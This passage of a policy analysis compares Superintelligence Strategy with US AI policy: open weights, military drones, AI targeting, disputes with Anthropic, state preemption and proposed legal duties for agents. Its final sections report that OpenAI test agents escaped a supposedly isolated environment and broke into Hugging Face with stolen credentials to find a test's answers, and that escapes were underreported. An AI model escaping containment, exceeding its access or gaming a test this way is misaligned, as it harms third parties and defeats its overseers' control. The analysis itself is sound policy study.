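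### The proposed ban on expert virologists

Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as expert-level virology, but they do not propose banning all open-weight models. They consider publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction potentially far worse than a rival superpower stealing those weights, because a release would also give terrorists access to them.

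Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can copy them, so withdrawing the original file does little to limit access. Users can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The developer's other safeguards, such as filtering requests and checking customers' identities, run on its own servers and do not apply to downloaded copies.

Chip controls do not solve this problem either, because a terrorist group that could never train a leading model might still be able to run one on a single server. The plan's support for open models conflicts most directly with nonproliferation on this point.

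An American ban would not stop Chinese developers from releasing similar models, so Superintelligence Strategy proposes an agreement between countries. It compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, under which governments agreed to give up weapons that could spread beyond anyone's control. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program, but a ban on publishing model weights would be easier to monitor because a public release is visible to everyone.

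The harder problem is deciding which models are too capable. Because users can train an open model further, developers need to test more than the version they ship. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In a 2025 experiment, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. Filtering does not eliminate the risk of an open release, however, because the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

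The plan has CAISI evaluate frontier models for biological and cyber risks in partnership with their developers. Those evaluations could identify a model that crosses the paper's line, but the plan does not give CAISI the power to stop its release.

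## Drones and AI in the military

The Pentagon has adopted the military measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* more fully than the limits that go with them. The paper argues that an army gains little from inventing a weapon if it doesn't build it into its operations. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, for example, but Germany made better use of tanks in the Second. The paper therefore recommends that armed forces acquire drones that do not depend on Chinese parts, and use AI in cyberattacks and in command and control (the systems officers use to follow a battle and give orders).

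China has already shown how it could exploit its hold on drone parts. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut off its battery supply. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone for several months.

The limits are brief. They consist of confidence-building measures for drones, such as crisis hotlines and routine exchanges between militaries, and explicit human approval of severe or escalatory attacks.

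### How a flash war could start

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that without such approval, there could be a "flash war", in which a small AI error leads to destructive reprisals before anyone can intervene. They compare it to the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when a trading program sold a large number of stock futures in a falling market. Other programs responded by selling too, and the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes. It recovered most of that loss within the next twenty minutes.

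A military version might go like this:

1. A patrol drone near a disputed island mistakes a fishing boat's radar for a weapon locking on to it, and jams the signal.
2. The other country's air defenses classify the jamming as the start of an attack and shoot the drone down.
3. The first country's software takes the loss as confirmation and recommends a strike on the missile battery that fired. An officer with seconds to decide accepts.
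4. The strike kills soldiers, and both governments now have a real attack to answer.

Selling in the 2010 flash crash eased after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. Opposing armies have no equivalent authority that can halt them both, so each has to build pauses into its own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues would put these pauses before the most dangerous attacks and worry less about small engagements. They also warn that human approval can become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept".

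The weakness of this division of labor is that machines could take the first two steps in the example without human approval, because neither looks severe on its own. The officer who must approve the third step then sees the situation as software has described it. Human approval can stop a flash war only if the officer has enough time and independent information to question that description.

### What the Action Plan asked of the Pentagon

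The Action Plan wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" while keeping it secure and reliable. In the AGORA copy, its main recommendations for the Pentagon are:

- to draw up a list of priority workflows for automation and, once AI can do one of them, to switch to it permanently and as fast as practicable;
- to establish a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems;
- to sign agreements with cloud companies that give the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

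According to Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025), the Pentagon had already tested AI in exercises, such as having it fly an aircraft against human pilots, but had no permanent virtual test environment. America's AI Action Plan recommends training, AI programs at the senior military colleges, and regular comparisons of how far American and rival forces have adopted AI.

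None of these recommendations sets a rule for human approval of attacks. The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends research on interpretability and control, and further work on the Pentagon's existing guidance on responsible AI. That research could make military AI safer, but it does not determine which decisions should stay with commanders.

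The plan has very little on drones. It recommends that the Commerce Department convene industry and government to identify supply chain problems in American drone and robot manufacturing. It covers cyber defense, such as sharing information about threats to power and water systems, but not the offensive cyber operations that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

### Drone orders and foreign parts

The plan could be brief about drones because Trump had signed two orders on them seven weeks earlier, on June 6, 2025. One, on domestic threats, set up a task force on hostile drones and directed the Federal Aviation Administration to create a process for restricting drone flights, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Airspace Sovereignty* (2025).

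Executive Order 14307, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (Federal Register, 2025), comes much closer to the paper's proposal. It directs agencies to favor American-made drones, calls for a list of foreign companies that pose supply chain risks, and gives the commerce secretary 90 days to act against foreign control of the supply chain. The Pentagon must give priority to American drones that comply with a 2019 law, which bars it from buying drones made in China or fitted with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or gimbals. The Pentagon may waive the law only when a mission absolutely requires it. But under the order, compliance must not delay the rapid adoption of drones, which gives commanders an argument for a waiver whenever American parts run short.

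The 2019 law does not cover motors or batteries, and Skydio lost its supply of batteries. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission partly filled this gap by refusing to approve new models of foreign-made drones and critical components, including motors and batteries. Models it had already approved could stay on sale. A month later it granted an exemption, lasting until the end of 2026, to drones on the Pentagon's approved list and those with enough American content. The restriction covers products from allies as well as China, which is more than Superintelligence Strategy asked for. But in January 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a separate proposal to restrict Chinese drones.

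The Department of Defense's July 10 memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) rescinded policies that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said had limited production and access. Hegseth promised to approve hundreds of American products and let military units buy and operate drones with less central control. Accompanying orders gave small drones the same priority as major weapons systems and sent the first ones to the Indo-Pacific, according to NGAUS, the National Guard's association. Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth wanted every Army squad to have small attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026.

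Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", referring to slow purchasing and timid training. He had a point, since Ukraine and Russia were each using more drones in a month than American units had in total. Hendrycks and colleagues share his urgency about production. But neither the June order nor Hegseth's memo proposes hotlines or exchanges to manage the encounters that so many drones will make more likely.

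### The Drone Dominance purchases

The Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's main effort to buy small drones, tests competing models in four rounds called Gauntlets and orders from the winners. Under the original plan, described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, twelve companies would make 30,000 one-way attack drones at $5,000 each in the first phase, and five companies would make 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last. NSWC Crane's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the Navy contracting office's request to industry, puts the total budget at $1.1 billion, or less than $3,700 for each of 300,000 drones.

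The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026 and led to orders for about 30,000 drones. Deliveries were slow. By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services, according to Edwards (2026) in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*. The first phase was due to end in July. In late August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that suppliers were short of parts. Pilots steer FPV ("first-person view") drones through a camera. The shortage supports *Superintelligence Strategy*'s emphasis on the supply chain, because orders for finished drones are of limited use if no one outside China makes enough components.

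The drones improved quickly. According to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), a reprinted Pentagon release, 49 companies brought 79 models to the qualifying round of the second Gauntlet. In the final at Fort Carson, Colorado, 19 companies flew 1,858 sorties. According to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026), all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 km.

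The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Officials said these drones are cheaper than the first batch and rely more on American suppliers. Several winners are American branches of foreign companies, including Croatia's Orqa and Israel's XTEND. Buying from them is compatible with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about dependence on China but does not call for each country to make everything itself. According to Harper, the program's goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

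Klare's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (2025) describes a two-part approach that combines cheap attack drones, the "low" end, with smaller numbers of expensive uncrewed combat vehicles. Some drones fall in between. In December 2025 the military deployed its first squadron of one-way attack drones to the Middle East. The squadron flies the LUCAS, a long-range model. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) shows that the Navy has launched the LUCAS from the USS Santa Barbara.

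In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. About 95% of the delivery was for defense against drones, which carries little risk of escalation.

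The Pentagon also plans to combine its drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is due to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. A single command could write common rules for drone encounters and be an obvious contact for foreign militaries, if the Pentagon gives it that job.

### AI in command and in cyberattacks

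Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims to make the military an "AI-first" force. Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that it includes AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. Under the strategy, officials must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also want the military to use AI in command, but to do so "carefully".

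The central system is Maven, a platform that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify targets. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 with them. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson says their ability to check the underlying work is eroding. If officers spent ten minutes on each target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 21 people an eight-hour shift, and reviewing 5,000 would take about 104 people. With only 21 people, each of the 5,000 targets would get about two minutes.

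The war with Iran in 2026 tested this system at scale. In late February an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school. Many critics blamed AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. Investigators later found that an intelligence analyst's note had gone unheeded and that military databases did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. AI may not have caused the mistake, but the people approving strikes are more likely to miss a crucial note like this one as the target list grows.

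Less is publicly known about cyberattacks. In July 2025, Congress provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific and $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI. An internal Pentagon memo from March 2026 indicated that the military used Anthropic's models in cyber warfare, nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. Washington has moved in the direction *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, but outsiders cannot tell whether it keeps to the paper's limit, because the rules on who must approve a cyberattack are largely classified.

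Adversaries use the same commercial models. Schuler reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had stopped an Iran-linked user who had used Claude models to gather data on American warships and look for weaknesses in the ships' satellite terminals.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic, whose Claude was then the leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use but that a supplier could not decide what the military may lawfully do.

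On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon canceled its contract with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI. Within hours of Trump's order, the United States used Anthropic's tools in an attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). The Pentagon gave its units six months to remove the tools. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

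The Pentagon went quickly from relying on Claude to banning it, which supports its argument that militaries building a model into their targeting need to know the supplier will not withdraw it in a crisis. But the dispute also removed a check from outside the chain of command. OpenAI's agreement bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so that part of the restriction loosens if the Pentagon loosens its policy.

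Anthropic's limit on weapons was in some respects stricter than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which might permit a drone that picks out an enemy truck by itself. Anthropic would not have let Claude control such a drone. Its limit was weaker in other respects, because its terms allowed a commander to use Claude's advice in planning a major attack as long as a person made the decision, even if they made it in a hurry.

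### The rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, sets Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. The Biden administration revised it in January 2023, and OpenAI's 2026 agreement cites that version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

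A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what kinds of target it may hit, so a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

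*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on the consequences of an attack, whereas the directive focuses mainly on the design of the weapon. An approved drone could hit a target that a rival considers vital without violating the directive. Other rules would normally prevent this, since commanders set rules of engagement and reserve the most sensitive strikes for senior officers or the president. But none of these rules imposes the paper's limit as a general requirement for human approval of escalatory attacks.

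The rule for nuclear weapons is clearer. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. A month earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is the closest the two countries have come to the paper's limit, but it has no means of verification and does not cover the warning systems that would inform a decision to launch.

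The Trump administration has been reluctant to accept international rules. In November 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons after supporting a similar one the year before. In February 2026 it and China declined to join 35 countries in a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. At UN talks in Geneva that November, the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. Governments instead gave experts two years to draft rules and left open whether the rules will be binding.

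A nonbinding text could still include the hotlines and exchanges that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, since neither needs a treaty. Pace is the larger problem, because the Drone Dominance Program is meant to finish buying its drones before even the faster Geneva timetable produces a draft.

### Hotlines with China

The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

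Military contacts with China improved somewhat under Trump. Morris and Gao (2025) note in *PLA Watch* that Hegseth held a video call with China's defense minister, Dong Jun, on September 9, 2025. The two met in Malaysia on October 31, and in November Hegseth said they had agreed to set up military channels to defuse any problems. These channels could be used in a drone incident, but they are general and do not set out how either side should handle a machine that acts in unintended ways. A call also takes minutes at best, so it could stop a flash war from growing into a longer one but would come too late to prevent the first exchange.

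### The Chinese ship

The best-known test of human review came in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) argued that the public was worrying about rogue AI while ignoring a near-clash between nuclear powers. The commentary relies on a CNN report by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

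According to Schuler, who summarizes that reporting, events unfolded as follows:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
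4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the error and called off the operation.

The evidence is fairly good but incomplete. CNN had four anonymous sources, two of whom described the boarding party. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say where the ship was going. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and no public document confirms the story.

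The claim about war is harder to support than the claim about the error. In November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized cargo bound from China to Iran, and no clash with China followed. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a graver step, especially in wartime, and a firefight on deck could have killed people on both sides. But Beijing would still have had to choose to retaliate. Biddle goes further and says the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required several more decisions by both governments.

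The episode was also not a flash war, because people took part at every stage and no Chinese system was responding at machine speed. It was closer to the other danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which people approve what a machine gives them. The analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's conclusion, and the familiar format then made it look like ordinary intelligence to everyone else.

Research suggests this reaction is common. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton study of "cognitive surrender", in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. Neither study examined military officers, who have training and superiors to answer to, but the analyst had both too.

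Human review did work, since someone checked the evidence before the boarding, but it came late and only after the routine checks had failed. According to CNN, the military had no single standard for verifying information from AI. The paper's limit would not have helped much, because the operation already depended on human orders. The officials needed a report that said which claims came from a chatbot and showed the original evidence for them.

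American intelligence has made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. President Jiang Zemin assured Washington that the accusation was false, but Washington did not believe him until inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients. A hotline might have brought the same assurance in 2026, but American officials might not have trusted it any more than they did in 1993.

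## State AI laws, federal preemption and legal duties for AI agents

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes holding AI agents to legal duties similar to those of a human assistant. No federal law does this, and the Trump administration has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI than into writing national rules for agents. The lack of such rules became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November under laws that long predate AI.

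### Care, honesty and loyalty

People have never agreed on how everyone ought to behave, but most societies still forbid murder, enforce contracts and make people pay for the harm they cause. Hendrycks and colleagues think the law can govern AI agents in the same way, without first settling what values an AI should have. They propose three duties:

- Reasonable care toward the public. An agent should be as cautious as a reasonable person in its position and avoid foreseeable harm of the kinds that tort and criminal law recognize. Causing offense does not count. Context matters, so an agent might explain weapons materials to a verified professional but not to a stranger.
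- Honesty. An agent should not say anything it knows to be false, even in casual conversation. It may decline to answer.
- Loyalty to its principal, the person or company it works for. An agent should put the principal's interests first, avoid self-dealing and conflicts of interest, and pass on what the principal needs to know to give informed consent.

Suppose an AI agent is selling a used car for an owner who would accept as little as $8,000. The agent may refuse to tell a buyer that price, but it may not invent a rival offer. It must tell the owner about serious offers, and it may not steer the sale toward a dealer who pays the agent's developer a commission.

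The honesty rule is stricter than the law for people, who may legally lie in most situations. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for this. Banning people from lying would chill free speech, which is less of a concern with AI. It is also easier to find out whether an AI lied, because developers can test it.

Within these limits, companies could give their agents whatever goals and personalities customers want. The paper presents this as a middle course between leaving AI to existing law and building "sanctimonious" systems that refuse anything that might offend.

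### Laws that depend on intent

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. The main federal hacking law, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. An AI agent that breaks into a server has committed the act, but courts have no settled way to decide what it intended, and its developer may not have intended the break-in. Hendrycks and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring that AI not carry out the acts the law is meant to prevent, whatever its state of mind.

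This solution doesn't fully work for honesty, because a rule against knowingly saying false things depends on what the agent knows. A tester could ask an agent the same question twice, once when it has nothing to gain and once when a false answer would win it a sale. Different answers would be evidence of lying. A court would find this harder because it would have to judge a single statement, perhaps from a model the developer had since replaced.

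Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies, mentions an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The agent lied if it made up the report to finish a task, but it was only careless if it confused two sets of facts. The police would have wasted their time either way, so the duty of care may prove more useful in court than the duty of honesty.

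### Who answers for an agent

Hendrycks and colleagues want each AI agent to carry a unique identifier that links it to a legal entity with humans behind it, rather than be legally accountable itself. A company run entirely by AI would not qualify as such an entity. Agents would by custom refuse to trade with any agent that lacked this link. Without identifiers, people who deal with an agent may not know who deployed it or how it has behaved in the past, and may have nobody to sue if it harms them.

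According to the paper, several kinds of business would grow up around the identifiers. Insurers would cover losses, and reputation systems would record how agents had behaved. "Action firewalls" would stop agents from taking improper actions. Other services would have people review an agent's decisions, mediate disputes or hold collateral that the agent would forfeit for misconduct.

The paper counts its legal proposals as competitiveness measures because these institutions are meant to "facilitate commerce", the purpose given in a diagram. Sellers are more willing to deal with an agent if they can check its record and recover their losses. If one purchase in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $2,000 on average, the expected loss is 20 cents per purchase, and an insurer could cover it for slightly more. But the insurer can set that price only if it knows how often agents fail and who is liable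 when they do. American insurers have been wary so far. Since January 2026, standard policy forms have allowed them to exclude generative AI from general liability coverage.

Besides its commercial purpose, the duty of loyalty appears in the paper as a response to the erosion of human control, because people are less likely to lose track of decisions they delegate if agents must keep them informed.

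Hendrycks and colleagues would postpone any decision on AI rights. They doubt that anyone will know soon whether AI is conscious, and they think granting rights would be irreversible. AIs with votes could also soon outnumber human voters, because a company can copy an agent in seconds, while raising a person takes decades.

The proposal would let an injured person use an agent's identifier to find out whom to sue, but it does not settle whether the developer, the company that deployed the agent or the user should pay, or whether they should pay even if they were not careless.

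### What the law already requires

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, already recognizes contracts formed by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal law from 2000 does much the same if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition is a narrow version of the link between agents and people that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

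Newer state laws mostly regulate AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It also bars materially false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law creates a general duty of care toward the public. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

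The table compares the paper's proposals with the closest existing laws.

| Proposal | Closest state law | Closest federal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Colorado's AI law as passed in 2024, for discrimination only | No general duty for AI |
| Honesty | California's ban on bots that hide their artificial identity to sell goods or influence votes | Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices |
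| Loyalty | General law on agents and their principals, written for people | Investment Advisers Act, which also covers firms that give automated advice |
| Identifiers | No general requirement | Voluntary standards work at NIST, begun in 2026 |
| No rights for now | Utah and Idaho laws that deny AI legal personhood | No equivalent |

Another California law, AB 316, comes close to the paper's idea that humans must answer for AI. Under the law, in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

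### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress can override state laws through federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta objected that AI was changing quickly and that states could respond more flexibly. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision from the bill.

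The Action Plan, published three weeks later, was milder. The AGORA copy says that federal AI funding should not go to states whose "burdensome" regulations would waste it, but also that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not define "prudent", so an agency could read the passage as allowing penalties for almost any state AI law or for almost none.

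The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) called the funding condition a reasonable incentive against a patchwork of state rules. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the retreat from the moratorium but doubted the condition would have much effect, because he could find no significant source of federal AI money for states to lose.

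The plan also moved away from *Superintelligence Strategy* on liability. The paper recommends clearer liability, partly because it gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards. The plan told the Federal Trade Commission to make sure that investigations begun under Biden did not advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation, and to revisit past orders. In December 2025 the commission set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose software could write fake customer reviews.

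Republican lawmakers tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach the language to the annual defense bill but failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that used the powers he already had. According to the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it directs:

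- the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws;
- the same department to deny states with listed laws part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, while other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws;
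- the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs;
- two presidential advisers to draft a bill that would set a single national framework.

The broadband provision avoided the problem Bullock had identified, because the program had roughly $20 billion left after paying for new networks. It also made the connection to AI much weaker, since a state could now lose money meant for internet access over how it regulated AI developers.

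The order says the proposed bill must not preempt several kinds of state law, including those on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. The only state law the order names is Colorado's, which required reasonable care against discrimination. The order says this law might force models to give false results to avoid treating groups differently. It therefore uses truthfulness as a reason to override state laws, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would make truthfulness a duty of every AI agent.

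### The order in court

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the new task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, expected the order to face legal hurdles that made its full effect uncertain.

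The order argues that some states regulate AI beyond their own borders. One likely obstacle to that argument is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though nearly all of the farms were in other states. A state that restricts which AI products companies may sell to its residents could rely on that decision.

The funding conditions are also open to challenge. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from making public safety grants conditional on cooperation with its immigration priorities. The ruling concerned a different program, but states could make a similar argument about broadband money.

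The Justice Department backed Elon Musk's company xAI in an unsuccessful attempt to suspend Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it violated the First Amendment. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed the same day.

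The decision is little guide to how other AI laws would fare, because the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The company argued on free speech grounds, so the case also did not test the order's claims about interstate commerce.

### Bills in Congress

By 2026, the main proposals in Congress combined preemption with some federal duties. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the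 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Requirements would depend on the developer's size.

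Senate negotiators were considering a bill closer to the paper's duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report from September based on unnamed sources. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

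Congress had passed none of these measures by early December 2026. Several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that September, but it is no substitute for legislation because people harmed by an agent cannot sue to enforce it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what it believed was an isolated environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents got into the company's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

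OpenAI says it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

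The state brought two kinds of claims. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures. Public nuisance law lets the state act against a danger to the whole community, as when California cities and counties used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

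OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

Fines alone might not change much. The state can seek $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be:

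80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

Counting each of the 700 agents separately would bring the penalty for the Hugging Face attack to $3.5 million, still a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every Californian whom the company's statements misled. For a million people, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant.

### What a duty of care for agents would add

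Hugging Face could already sue OpenAI for negligence, but it would have to show that OpenAI itself was careless. OpenAI could answer that it isolated and monitored its models about as well as its competitors. That defense has limits, because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though few other owners had them. Still, Hugging Face would need evidence about OpenAI's internal testing, and California says the company has been slow to hand it over.

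The paper's duty would focus on the agent's behavior. A reasonable person taking a test would not break into another company's servers to find the answers, so the agents would clearly have breached the duty. If OpenAI were responsible for its agents as an employer is for its employees, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI had been careless.

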